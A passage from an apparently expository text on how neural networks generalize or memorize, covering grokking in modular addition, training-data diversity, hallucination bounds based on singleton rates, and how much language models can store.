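| 401 | 160,801 | 5% or 10% | Never generalized |
| 401 | 160,801 | 20% or 30% | Generalized at once |

The larger table needed more rows, but a smaller share of its total. For modulus 113, 3,831 rows were enough, while for modulus 401 even 16,080 were too few.

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical explanation. Early in training, a network's parameters are still close to their random starting values, so it behaves approximately like a kernel method. Such a method compares a new input with every training example using a fixed measure of similarity, then combines the examples' outputs based on the results. Nothing in the random starting values makes the symbol for 3 more similar to the symbol for 4 than to the symbol for 90, so these comparisons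 cannot use the order of the numbers.

For a learner like this, the addition table is no easier to learn than the same table with its symbols shuffled at random. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that such a learner needs at least a fixed fraction of all p² rows, however large the modulus p is. With fewer, its expected squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. The proof covers only squared error. A model can choose the right answer and still have a large squared error, so it remains open whether the same limit holds for the share of wrong answers.

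Once the network changes its features, much less data is enough. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that if a network with one hidden layer fits the training data by a wide margin relative to the size of its largest parameter, its error becomes small once the number of examples is well above p^(5/3), ignoring logarithms. That is a fraction p^(−1/3) of the table's p² rows. If the modulus is eight times as large, the table has 64 times as many rows, but 32 times as many examples are enough, so the fraction halves.

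The thresholds in the table above are consistent with this rate. For the modulus 113, the threshold lay between 20% and 30%. Multiplying that range by (401/113)^(−1/3), or about 0.66, gives a predicted threshold between 13% and 20% for the modulus 401. In the table, 10% failed and 20% worked for that modulus. This is only a rough check, since Nanda and colleagues used a different kind of network and few settings.

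The theorem about wide margins does not prove that training will find such a network. In experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, training did find one when they added a tiny penalty on the largest parameter. The network's measure of similarity stayed almost constant until the network had fitted its training rows and then changed drastically, both in networks with one hidden layer and in transformers. When they started training with smaller parameters, the network had to change its features before it could fit the data, and the delay between fitting the data and finding the rule shrank or disappeared. But training also became slower, so the network did not find the rule sooner.

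Even networks that learn features use far more examples than the task requires in principle. A learner that already knew the operation was addition modulo 113 would only need to learn which symbol stood for which number. Each example narrows the possibilities by a factor of at most 113, so the learner would need at least about 90 examples. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 3,831.

### From small tables to other tasks

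These experiments used complete, error-free tables that each followed a single operation. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use many more mechanisms for much harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work even for one small network. Mohamadi and colleagues list studies that found delayed generalization outside remainder arithmetic, including in image classifiers.

The share of the table needed to learn modular addition is harder to apply to photographs and text. No dataset contains close to 20% of all possible photographs. The required share also falls too slowly, as p^(−1/3), to explain how networks learn from so few examples. Leaving constants aside, the modulus would have to be 10^18 before one row in a million was enough. Photographs and text give a learner more to start from than arbitrary symbols do, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and words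 recur in similar contexts. The hierarchies described earlier can also be learned from a much smaller share of the possible examples than a table of two-number sums. Sums of many numbers bring further difficulties, which depend on the choice of examples.

The distinction between fitting the data with fixed features and learning new features does carry over. A network can have the same training error in both cases but need very different amounts of data to fill in the remaining rows of the table correctly.

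### What "simple" means

Many researchers summarize such findings by saying that networks generalize because they prefer simple rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation draws its credibility from a different kind of result. Classical guarantees such as the Occam bound depend on the number of candidate rules, and the candidates need not be simple. If the candidates are 1,000 random tables with a million rows each, none can be described briefly, yet the bound requires only about 1,150 examples to choose among them at ε = δ = 0.01.

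Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of one particular model to good generalization, and they doubt that there will be one, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the model. The bound for rules of different lengths gives shorter rules a better guarantee, but different rules would be short in a different language. Explaining why large networks succeed therefore also requires assuming that the rules they prefer tend to be right about the world. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that calling those rules "simple" makes this assumption look like an established principle.

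The experiments support part of the objection, since they measure simplicity in several ways. Mingard and colleagues compressed the output column, Goldblum and colleagues used the length of a repeating block or of a formula, and weight decay acts on the size of the parameters. These measures can give different results. For example, the table for x³ + xy² + y has a short formula, but the network treated it as noise.

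The objection is weaker against the argument in four premises, which already separates the learner's preference from the patterns in the table. Mingard and colleagues tested the two together and found that a strong preference for compressible columns helped when the true column was compressible but was of little use when it was very complex. For photographs and text, the evidence that the preference matches the patterns is also empirical and comes mainly from accuracy on rows kept out of training. That evidence covers only the kinds of input in the test, and a simple rule may succeed on those even if it is the wrong one.

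## Which examples are needed

The Occam bound depends on the number of examples but not on their content, because it assumes they are drawn at random from the same distribution the model will be used on. Developers often collect data in other ways, and then a small, varied dataset can be more useful than a large, repetitive one.

### Three rows against four

In the eight-row example, the output was always one of the three input bits or its opposite, which left six possible tables. Three rows are enough to tell these six apart.

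| Rule | Output for 000 | Output for 100 | Output for 010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite of the first bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite of the second bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposite of the third bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No two lines are the same, so these outputs identify any of the six rules. Two rows would not always be enough, because two yes-or-no outputs have only four combinations.

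Now suppose the dataset consists of the four rows whose first two bits are equal: 000, 001, 110 and 111. The learner has seen half the table but cannot tell whether the output copies the first bit or the second. More copies of these rows would not help. If the true rule is to copy the first bit and the learner settles on the second, it gets all four remaining rows wrong, because the two bits differ there. A rule that fits the data but fails elsewhere is called a shortcut.

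The four-row dataset is larger but less diverse. A dataset's diversity is how much of the relevant variation it covers, and which variation is relevant depends on which rules the learner still has to tell apart. Random draws from the whole table would soon supply the missing variation. Half of the rows separate the first bit from the second, so the chance that ten random examples all fail to do so is 1 in 1,024.

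### Adding sixteen numbers

Random draws can still be poor training data if the learner cannot find the rule in them. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add 16 numbers modulo 257. The exhaustive table has 257^16 rows, or about 3.6 × 10^38. The researchers used 10 million distinct examples, about one row in every 3.6 × 10^31, and showed the network each one ten times. They report a share of 2.76 × 10^−31, which matches the 100 million examples counted with repeats but is ten times too high for the distinct examples.

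The network received each number as a point on a circle, so it did not have to learn the circular arrangement, as the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied did. An answer counted as correct if it differed from the true remainder by at most 0.5% of the modulus, or about 1.3, so guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

The test used 100,000 new inputs with all 16 numbers drawn at random. A network trained with a standard loss function on inputs drawn the same way scored 1.3%. The full method scored 99.8%. It added training inputs that contained many zeros and used a new loss function that penalizes outputs near the centre of the circle. Separate comparisons show which of these two changes mattered.

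| Training inputs | Loss function | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers random | Standard | 1.3% |
| All numbers random | New | 1.2% |
| Many inputs with zeros | Standard | 99.9% |
| Many inputs with zeros | New | 99.8% |

At this size, the entire gain comes from the choice of examples. The new loss function did help on a harder problem, recovering the secret key in a simplified version of an encryption scheme. Attempts succeeded 10 to 20% of the time with it and never without it.

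To make a training input, the researchers first chose how many of the 16 places to fill, with larger counts more likely. They put random numbers in those places and zeros in the rest. By their formula, about 15% of the inputs have every place filled, and about a third have at least eight zeros. If all 16 numbers were instead drawn at random, fewer than one input in 10^15 would have that many zeros, so a dataset of 10 million would almost certainly contain none.

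Saxena and colleagues also varied the number of distinct examples while keeping the total amount of training the same. With only 100,000 distinct examples, each repeated 1,000 times, accuracy was 99.3%. The random dataset, which had left the network at chance accuracy, was 100 times larger. Only about 14,000 of the 100,000 inputs had no zeros, whereas about 94% of the test inputs had none. The number of distinct examples mattered more for longer sums. With 128 numbers, accuracy was 86.1% for 100,000 distinct examples and 96.1% for 10 million.

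### Why easy examples help

The network did not find the rule, although the random examples contained enough information. A short program can add 16 numbers and take the remainder, and the network had more than a hundred times as many examples as the Occam bound requires for a 1,000-bit rule with an error rate of 1%.

As with parity, knowing all but one of the inputs gives no information about the answer. A network that has learned to add only some of the numbers therefore does no better than one that has learned nothing, so there is no signal of progress during training. Inputs with many zeros provide that signal. When only one number is nonzero, the answer is that number, and when two are nonzero, the task is just adding two numbers. Saxena and colleagues followed a network as it learned to add 64 numbers and found that it became accurate on inputs with few nonzero numbers before those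 with many.

The method worked about as well when the researchers replaced zero with an arbitrary fixed number, such as 160 for the modulus 257. Filling an input with 160s does not make the total smaller, so the benefit probably comes from having fewer numbers that vary.

The proportion of easy examples also matters. For sums of 128 numbers, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.7% when inputs were equally likely to have any number of filled places, which made easy inputs more common. The effect was much stronger for parity on strings of 256 bits. Networks trained only on full-length strings got 50.2% right, no better than guessing. Training on a mixture of lengths that favoured long strings raised accuracy to 99.4%. When all lengths were equally common, accuracy was 50.2% again, even though that dataset was the most varied of the three by a simple count of lengths.

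Easy examples do not make every operation learnable. When networks had to multiply 16 numbers modulo 3,329, those trained with the varied data had an error of at most 1% of the modulus only 3% of the time, compared with 2% for those trained on random inputs.

The researchers also tried curriculum learning, in which a network trains first on easy examples and then on the full range. For 16 numbers, this worked as well as mixing the examples throughout. For 128 numbers modulo 257, it averaged 85.1% over eight runs, which varied widely, while the mixture averaged 95.8%.

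### Same inputs, easier questions

Adding zeros makes the training inputs differ from the test inputs. Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, examine this side effect. For N numbers modulo q, a random input has no zeros with probability (1 − 1/q)^N. If a model's average error on such inputs is at least ε and its error on the training distribution is at most δ, then its test error exceeds its training error by at least

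ε × (1 − 1/q)^N − δ.

The formula describes what would happen if a network learned the inputs with zeros and failed on the others. The 99.8% result shows that networks need not behave this way. Kikuchi and colleagues say they do not intend the analysis as a criticism of the earlier work, because even the training error barely falls without some easier problems.

Their alternative keeps all the inputs random and varies the modulus. For a fixed share of the training examples, between 10% and 40%, the network has to give the remainder for a modulus four to nine times the original. A sum of 16 random numbers below 257 passes a multiple of 257 about eight times on average, but a multiple of five times 257 only once or twice. The task with the larger modulus is therefore closer to ordinary addition, which networks learn easily.

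In the researchers' tests with 16 numbers modulo 257, this method gave exactly the right answer 93.0% of the time after training on 100,000 examples, compared with 11.8% for the method with zeros. With a million examples, the figures were 99.4% and 63.8%. The method with zeros also failed more often when the researchers changed details of the network, such as its starting parameters.

The comparison probably understates what the method with zeros can do. Kikuchi and colleagues went through their data only ten times, while Saxena and colleagues went through a million examples 100 times and reached 99.8%, though under a looser definition of a correct answer. The new method also uses the remainder for the larger modulus, which gives more information about the total, so someone who has only the original remainders cannot use it. Still, the experiment shows that useful variety in a dataset can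 come from the questions paired with the inputs as well as from the inputs themselves.

### How many different tasks

Large language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in their prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. A training dataset for it can contain a huge number of prompts from a small number of tasks, so in-context learning is a good setting for separating the effect of task diversity from the effect of the number of prompts.

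Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used tasks that consist of eight hidden weights. To get an output, one multiplies eight input numbers by the weights, adds up the results and adds some random noise. The transformer sees up to 16 inputs from the same task, one after another, and predicts each output from the pairs before it. There are two good ways to do this:

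- A memorizing method keeps a list of the training tasks, checks which of them fit the pairs in the prompt, and averages their predictions.
- Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the weights from the pairs alone, so it also works for tasks outside the training data.

The memorizing method is the best possible on the training tasks, so training pushes a network toward it. The main experiment trained each network on 128 million sequences with fresh inputs and varied only the number of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like the memorizing method and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks rose, their predictions approached those of ridge regression.

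The researchers then gave the networks two or four times as many sequences from the same tasks. When the number of tasks was somewhat below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, the extra data moved the networks' predictions on new tasks further from ridge regression, while above the threshold it moved them closer. Extra data from a narrow set of tasks can therefore make a model worse at tasks outside that set.

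The threshold was low compared with the number of possible tasks. It roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from about 16,000 at 8 weights to 32,000 at 16 and 65,000 at 32. It would grow exponentially with the number of weights if the training tasks had to lie close to every possible task. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, while making a small network larger raised it.

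Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this account in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. Raventós and colleagues had measured only the distance to ridge regression, and concluded that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured the distance to the memorizing method and found that networks kept approaching it too, and faster than they approached ridge regression. With 64 tasks, a network first moved closer to ridge regression and later moved away from it. The researchers think this would happen at every number of tasks they examined if training went on long enough, but at 256 and 512 tasks their runs of 100,000 steps ended before any reversal.

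They explain the change as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The memorizing method fits the training data better, but its description has to include every task. If N is the amount of training, the model favours memorizing once

γ × N^(1−α) × (advantage in loss) > (extra complexity).

The constants α and γ, and a third constant inside the complexity term, come from fitting the formula to the networks' behaviour. If α is 1/2, doubling the extra complexity quadruples the training needed before the networks switch to memorizing. Adding tasks increases the complexity and also reduces the advantage in loss, because the gap between the two methods shrinks with more tasks. The training needed before the switch therefore grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as the experiments confirmed. If the advantage in loss gets close to zero, the switch may never happen.

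In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found a threshold in training set size even though their network had enough room to memorize. The network received a list of 100 items with labels, followed by one of the items again without its label. It could copy the label from the list, which also works for new items, or recall it from training. It learned to recall when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 labelled items, and to copy when it had far more.

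Nguyen and Reddy describe this as a race between two parts of the network. Memorization time grows roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7, and the time to learn copying grows in proportion to the length of the list. If the network memorizes the items first, no error remains to make it learn the general method. The theory predicts that the threshold number of items grows as the list length to the power 1.43, and the measured power was 1.41, so a list twice as long requires about 2.7 times as many items. Close to the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting parameters usually learned one method or the other, and rarely a mixture.

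The researchers also found that far more networks failed to learn copying when every list had to contain exactly 50 items with each label. In a random list, one label is usually a little more common, and the item at the end is slightly more likely to have that label. This weak clue helps the network start using the list, and balancing the labels removes it.

Capacity may still set a second threshold. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained networks on sequences from K different random processes, each with ten states, where the next state depends only on the current one. Below the first threshold, the networks memorized the processes. Above it, they learned a general method, but with moderate K they later switched to memorizing. The time before the switch grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is the second threshold, so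 halving the distance to K₂ quadrupled the time. Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that above K₂ the general method lasts indefinitely because the network can no longer store the processes reliably, though no finite training run could confirm this.

In all these experiments, diversity helps by making memorizing slower or harder, but the results don't provide a number that developers could apply elsewhere. Wurgaft and colleagues' networks kept the general method throughout training with a few hundred tasks, while Raventós and colleagues found a threshold above 16,000, and nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of web pages.

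### How wide a range of tasks

A dataset can contain many tasks that are all alike. In the experiments above, the training tasks came from the same distribution as the new ones, so a large number of them also covered a wide range. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the range separately from the number of tasks.

Each task was again a set of weights, this time ten, scaled so that the task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole. A 90-degree cap covers half the sphere, and a 180-degree cap covers all of it. The researchers then tested the transformers on tasks at every distance from the pole, up to almost the opposite side.

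With caps smaller than about 120 degrees, the networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including on the part of the sphere they had never seen. With noise in the outputs, this change happened at about 135 degrees.

However, the unseen part was small. A cap of 120 degrees covers 75% of a sphere in three dimensions and about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions. Once the cap extends past 90 degrees, it contains the opposite of every unseen task, which gives the same outputs with the sign reversed. The new tasks were therefore outside the training range but closely related to tasks within it.

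The change happened at about the same angle in three dimensions as in ten, so the share of the sphere that the cap covers does not explain it by itself. Some transfer also began at much smaller angles. Networks trained on a 45-degree cap, which covers less than 1% of the sphere in ten dimensions, did somewhat better outside the cap than a method limited to answers from the cap could.

Goddard and colleagues found that networks did well on new tasks everywhere only if they had been trained on many tasks from a wide cap. They trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, with caps of every size. Networks trained on few tasks failed even on new tasks from inside a wide cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks inside it but not outside.

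Narrow training also had an advantage. When the prompt contained only a few pairs, networks trained on small caps were more accurate within their range than ordinary least squares, a general method that assumes nothing about the weights. They could fill in missing information from what they had learned about the range, which a network trained on the whole sphere cannot do. More diverse training can therefore make a model worse if it will only be used on a narrow set of tasks.

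Training data that varies along one dimension of a task may not help a model with changes along another. Goddard and colleagues cite work in which transformers failed on familiar kinds of tasks when the input numbers came from a different distribution. In another study they cite, training on a variety of tasks did not help when the relation between inputs and outputs took a new form.

### Robots in new homes

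Robotics offers a more practical test, because a robot trained in a few rooms has to cope with different furniture, lighting and objects elsewhere. In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence describes a robot model for household chores such as clearing dishes and putting away clothes. The researchers trained versions of it on data from 3 to 104 locations, giving each version the same number of examples in this stage of training, and then tested the robots in homes that were not in the data.

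Performance generally improved with the number of locations, and the amount of data cannot explain this improvement. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one that had trained on data from the test homes themselves. But the model had also learned from other kinds of robots and from images and text, so the result does not mean that 104 locations would be enough without that other data.

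### Does diverse data only make the test familiar?

A sceptic could say that diverse data does not help a model generalize. More varied examples may just be more likely to include something close to each test case, so fewer cases are really new.

The sums of 16 numbers are a clear counterexample. The network learned nothing from random training inputs, which had the same distribution as the test inputs, but it did learn from inputs with zeros, which resembled the test inputs less. The objection is harder to dismiss for data from the internet, where nobody knows in advance what the training set contains.

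Much of the dispute concerns CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs collected online. Earlier image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs lost much of their accuracy on sketches, paintings and unusual photographs of the same objects, while CLIP lost far less. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang and colleagues (2022) tested whether the captions made CLIP more robust. They recovered the original captions for part of ImageNet and trained models on them, but these models were no more robust. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from its more diverse training images.

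That conclusion also fits the sceptic's explanation, since a huge collection of web images includes sketches and paintings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They took LAION, a public set of captioned images, and removed the images most similar to the test images until the closest remaining matches were no closer than those in ImageNet. CLIP models trained on the rest did worse on some tests but still performed well overall, so very similar images could not account for most of CLIP's advantage.

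Removing near matches leaves other sketches in the data, and a model can learn from them what sketches generally look like. In a second 2024 study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and other colleagues therefore separated images by style. They trained CLIP models on natural photographs alone and tested them on drawings and other renditions. These models did much worse than models whose data included renditions, and the researchers concluded that examples of the same style explain a significant part of CLIP's performance.

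The two studies are compatible. A model does not need a near copy of each test image, but it benefits from training on other images in the same style. CLIP's success on sketches therefore depends partly on familiar data, which is a problem for anyone who counts every sketch as a new kind of input. It is less of a problem for the argument in four premises, because the third premise only requires the dataset to show the patterns that the model will need. If a sketch of a cat shares some of those patterns only with other sketches, photographs alone do not meet that requirement, however many there are.

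## What has no pattern and must be stored

Some rows of a table have nothing in common with any other row. Learning other people's birthdays, for example, doesn't help anyone work out a stranger's. By contrast, someone who can add will get 4,817 + 2,365 right without having seen that sum before, and someone who knows English grammar can form the plural of a new noun.

Suppose a table gives the birthdays of a million people. After seeing 999,999 rows, a learner still has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the last one, ignoring leap days and small differences between seasons. Storing the answers takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits per person, or about a megabyte in total. The first premise of the argument fails here, so the dataset must contain every row the model will need.

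Many texts mix information that follows a pattern with information that doesn't. In the sentence "Ana was born on 4 March", the word order follows rules, and a learner can work out that a question about a birthday calls for a date. Only the choice of date has no pattern. A language model can therefore learn the form of such an answer without learning the correct date, which is why its wrong answers look just like right ones.

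### Facts that appear once

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calculates a minimum rate for such errors when the facts are arbitrary. The paper defines facts as arbitrary when each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers and independently of the answers to other questions. It also assumes that the training data contains no mistakes.

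Their result depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. Suppose the data contains 100 million birthday statements, and for 20 million of them, the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the data. The singleton rate is then 20%. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that no other statement gives that person's birthday. A new question from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed statement, so about 20% of new questions will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the data. A model that answers these questions has to guess, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its overall error rate will therefore be close to 20% even if it remembers every statement it has seen. Kalai and colleagues trace this way of estimating what is missing to Alan Turing.

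The errors in this calculation concern people who never appear in the data. The calculation uses the people who appear once only to estimate how many are missing. The singleton rate is also a share of statements, not people. If the other 80 million statements were about five million people, 80% of the people in the data would appear once, but the singleton rate would still be 20%.

The full theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

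error ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model is. Calibration means that probabilities match frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days.

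For the 100 million statements, the second and third terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model has an error of at least 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient method can keep the error at or below about 20.1%. With only 100,000 statements, the third term alone is 33 percentage points, so the theorem no longer guarantees a minimum error above zero.

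To prove the theorem, Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier that sorts statements into true and false. For birthdays, the classifier accepts a statement if the model gives that date a probability above 1/364. They test it on an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones. A model that guesses evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365 for an unknown person, so the classifier rejects every true statement about such people. These are 20% of the true statements, so the classifier is wrong on at least 10% of the mixture. Under a more general theorem, the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's, which again gives 20%.

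Kalai and Vempala had already proved a related bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) sets out its assumptions, including that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but native languages don't, because the country a person lives in often indicates their native language. A model could therefore do much better than the bound on such facts.

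### What abstaining changes

The bound applies to a calibrated model that always answers. A model that gives the right date for everyone in its data and replies "I don't know" about everyone else makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model is no longer calibrated to its training data. It replies "I don't know" to 20% of questions, and the training text never contains that reply, so δ is 0.2 and the bound falls to zero. The model still answers only 80% of the questions, and it can answer the rest only if someone supplies the missing rows, for example in a document it can look up.

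The first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, pushes it towards calibration. If the model gives too much probability to the statements it favours, scaling those probabilities down reduces the loss, so training tends to do this. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage and less so after further training.

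Further training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining earns. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for each wrong answer. A random guess would then lose almost nine points on average, while abstaining would score zero.

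OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that models can avoid hallucinating but can't be perfectly accurate, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The database is a lookup table for facts without a pattern, and the calculator handles questions whose answers follow from a rule.

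### Why rare examples are worth storing

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model would be less accurate if it stored no oddities and kept only the patterns that many examples share.

He treats each class as a mixture of many kinds. Photographs of birds, for instance, show different species from different angles and in different surroundings. A few kinds are common and many are rare, which statisticians call a long tail. The learner often cannot tell which class a kind belongs to until it has seen an example of that kind.

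Feldman considers a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. Some belong to kinds that make up around one input in 50,000, which will probably come up again, so storing their labels is useful. Others belong to kinds that make up only about one input in half a million, and storing their labels brings little benefit. A single example doesn't show which sort it is, so the learner has to store both sorts of label to keep the useful ones.

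Each singleton that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. Ignoring all of them would add 17% × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. With ten equally common classes, guessing gets a tenth of them right anyway, which reduces the increase to Feldman's figure of about 7 points. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15% in this case, because by Turing's estimate about 17% of new inputs are of kinds that the data lacks, and guessing gets a tenth of those right. The 7 points from ignoring singletons are added to that 15%.

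Feldman defines how far a learner has memorized a label as the probability that the model gets the example right after training on the whole dataset, minus that probability after training without the example. The average of this difference over many datasets equals the gap between training and test accuracy, so it is roughly 14% for the convolutional network that learned the true CIFAR-10 labels. In Feldman's model, a stored label is more useful than a stored birthday because it also helps classify other photographs of the same kind.

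As evidence, he cites training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much any one example can affect the model. One such method lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. The loss may not come entirely from rare examples, since these methods also make it harder to learn from common ones.

The argument depends on labels that the learner cannot predict from other kinds of example. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results carry over to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model may also benefit from memorization by combining rare features it has memorized separately.

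### How much a model can store

Networks can fit random labels, but only up to a limit. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this limit by training small language models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token, so it contained exactly 704 bits of information. After training, the researchers calculated how many fewer bits it would take to encode the sequences with the model's help than without it, and counted the difference as the amount the model had stored.

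As the dataset grew, the saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Each parameter had 16 bits, so most of the bits held none of the data. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower limits, because training might not find the best way to store the data.

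Other experiments give different values.

| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | About 3.6 |
| *Physics of Language Models* (2024) | Invented facts, each seen 1,000 times | About 2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) | Random labels | About 0.8 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) | Random sequences, using a small set of parameters added to a trained model | Up to 2.0, possibly more |

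Capacity therefore depends on the network, the material and the length of training, though in several of these studies it grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the birthdays of eight billion people would take about 34 billion parameters. Large models have room for that, so the main obstacle is that most of those birthdays are missing from the training data.

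The need for repetition is another obstacle. Morris and colleagues showed their models each random sequence at least 250 times. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks, but only with enough training. Lu and colleagues, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), are less optimistic. They estimate that storing every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A model may fail to store a birthday it has seen only once, which would push its error above the singleton bound.

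These measurements also imply a limit on how much text a language model can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter from small models holds at that size, the model could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. It could therefore store only a small part of its training text word for word.

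Researchers trained models on web text with duplicates removed, then gave them the first half of a 64-token passage to complete. Models with very small training sets reproduced every training passage. With large enough training sets, models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so their successes came from patterns in the language. This result applies to average passages that appear once. A model could still store many texts that appear thousands of times online, such as famous poems, within its capacity.

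Models in these experiments began to improve on new text once the dataset exceeded their capacity, possibly because a full model has to share information between examples. But models don't always have to be full to generalize, since the small networks trained on modular addition learned the rule after storing all their training rows.

### Language models as lookup tables

A model has too little capacity to store all its training text, but it might still depend on having seen similar tasks. Cunningham claims in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a short and visibly unfinished note from April 2026, that a large language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Such models have more training data than people but are worse at generalizing from it.

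Tasks vary in how difficult they are and in how often people face them. The theory predicts that rarity should matter more for a language model's success than for a person's. Cunningham's example is "chmess", chess with slightly changed rules. A typical person might play chess somewhat better than chmess, while a typical language model should be far better at chess.

A model can still do a rare task if the task breaks down into common ones. Few texts contain a request for both the product of 132 and 832 and the capital of Bolivia, but each question is ordinary on its own. This may also explain why models tend to fail at long tasks, which are more likely to include an unusual step. If each step has a 95% chance of being familiar, a task with 20 steps has only a 36% chance of having only familiar steps.

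The note contains no experiment that tests the prediction. The chess network tested on made-up boards gives some indirect evidence, although it was not a language model. It chose much worse moves on those boards, as the theory would predict, but most of its moves were still legal.

A bigger difficulty is that Cunningham does not define "sufficiently similar". If two tasks are similar whenever the same rule solves them, the theory is compatible with everything in the argument from four premises. The comparison with a lookup table is then misleading, because a lookup table gives no answer for a missing row, however similar the other rows are. If two tasks are similar only when their wording or numbers are nearly the same, the theory is stronger, and experiments can test it.

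### Which documents affect an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents that influenced particular answers. They studied two of Cohere's language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

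The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. That would take far too much computation, so the researchers estimated how the probability of an answer would change if a document counted slightly more or less in training. They did this for a sample of five million documents and, for each question, searched the 500 most influential.

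For the 7-billion-parameter model, the most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain why its figure for them was lower. But for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to mathematical steps elsewhere in the sample, in less influential documents.

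The documents that influenced answers to mathematical questions often showed a method. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

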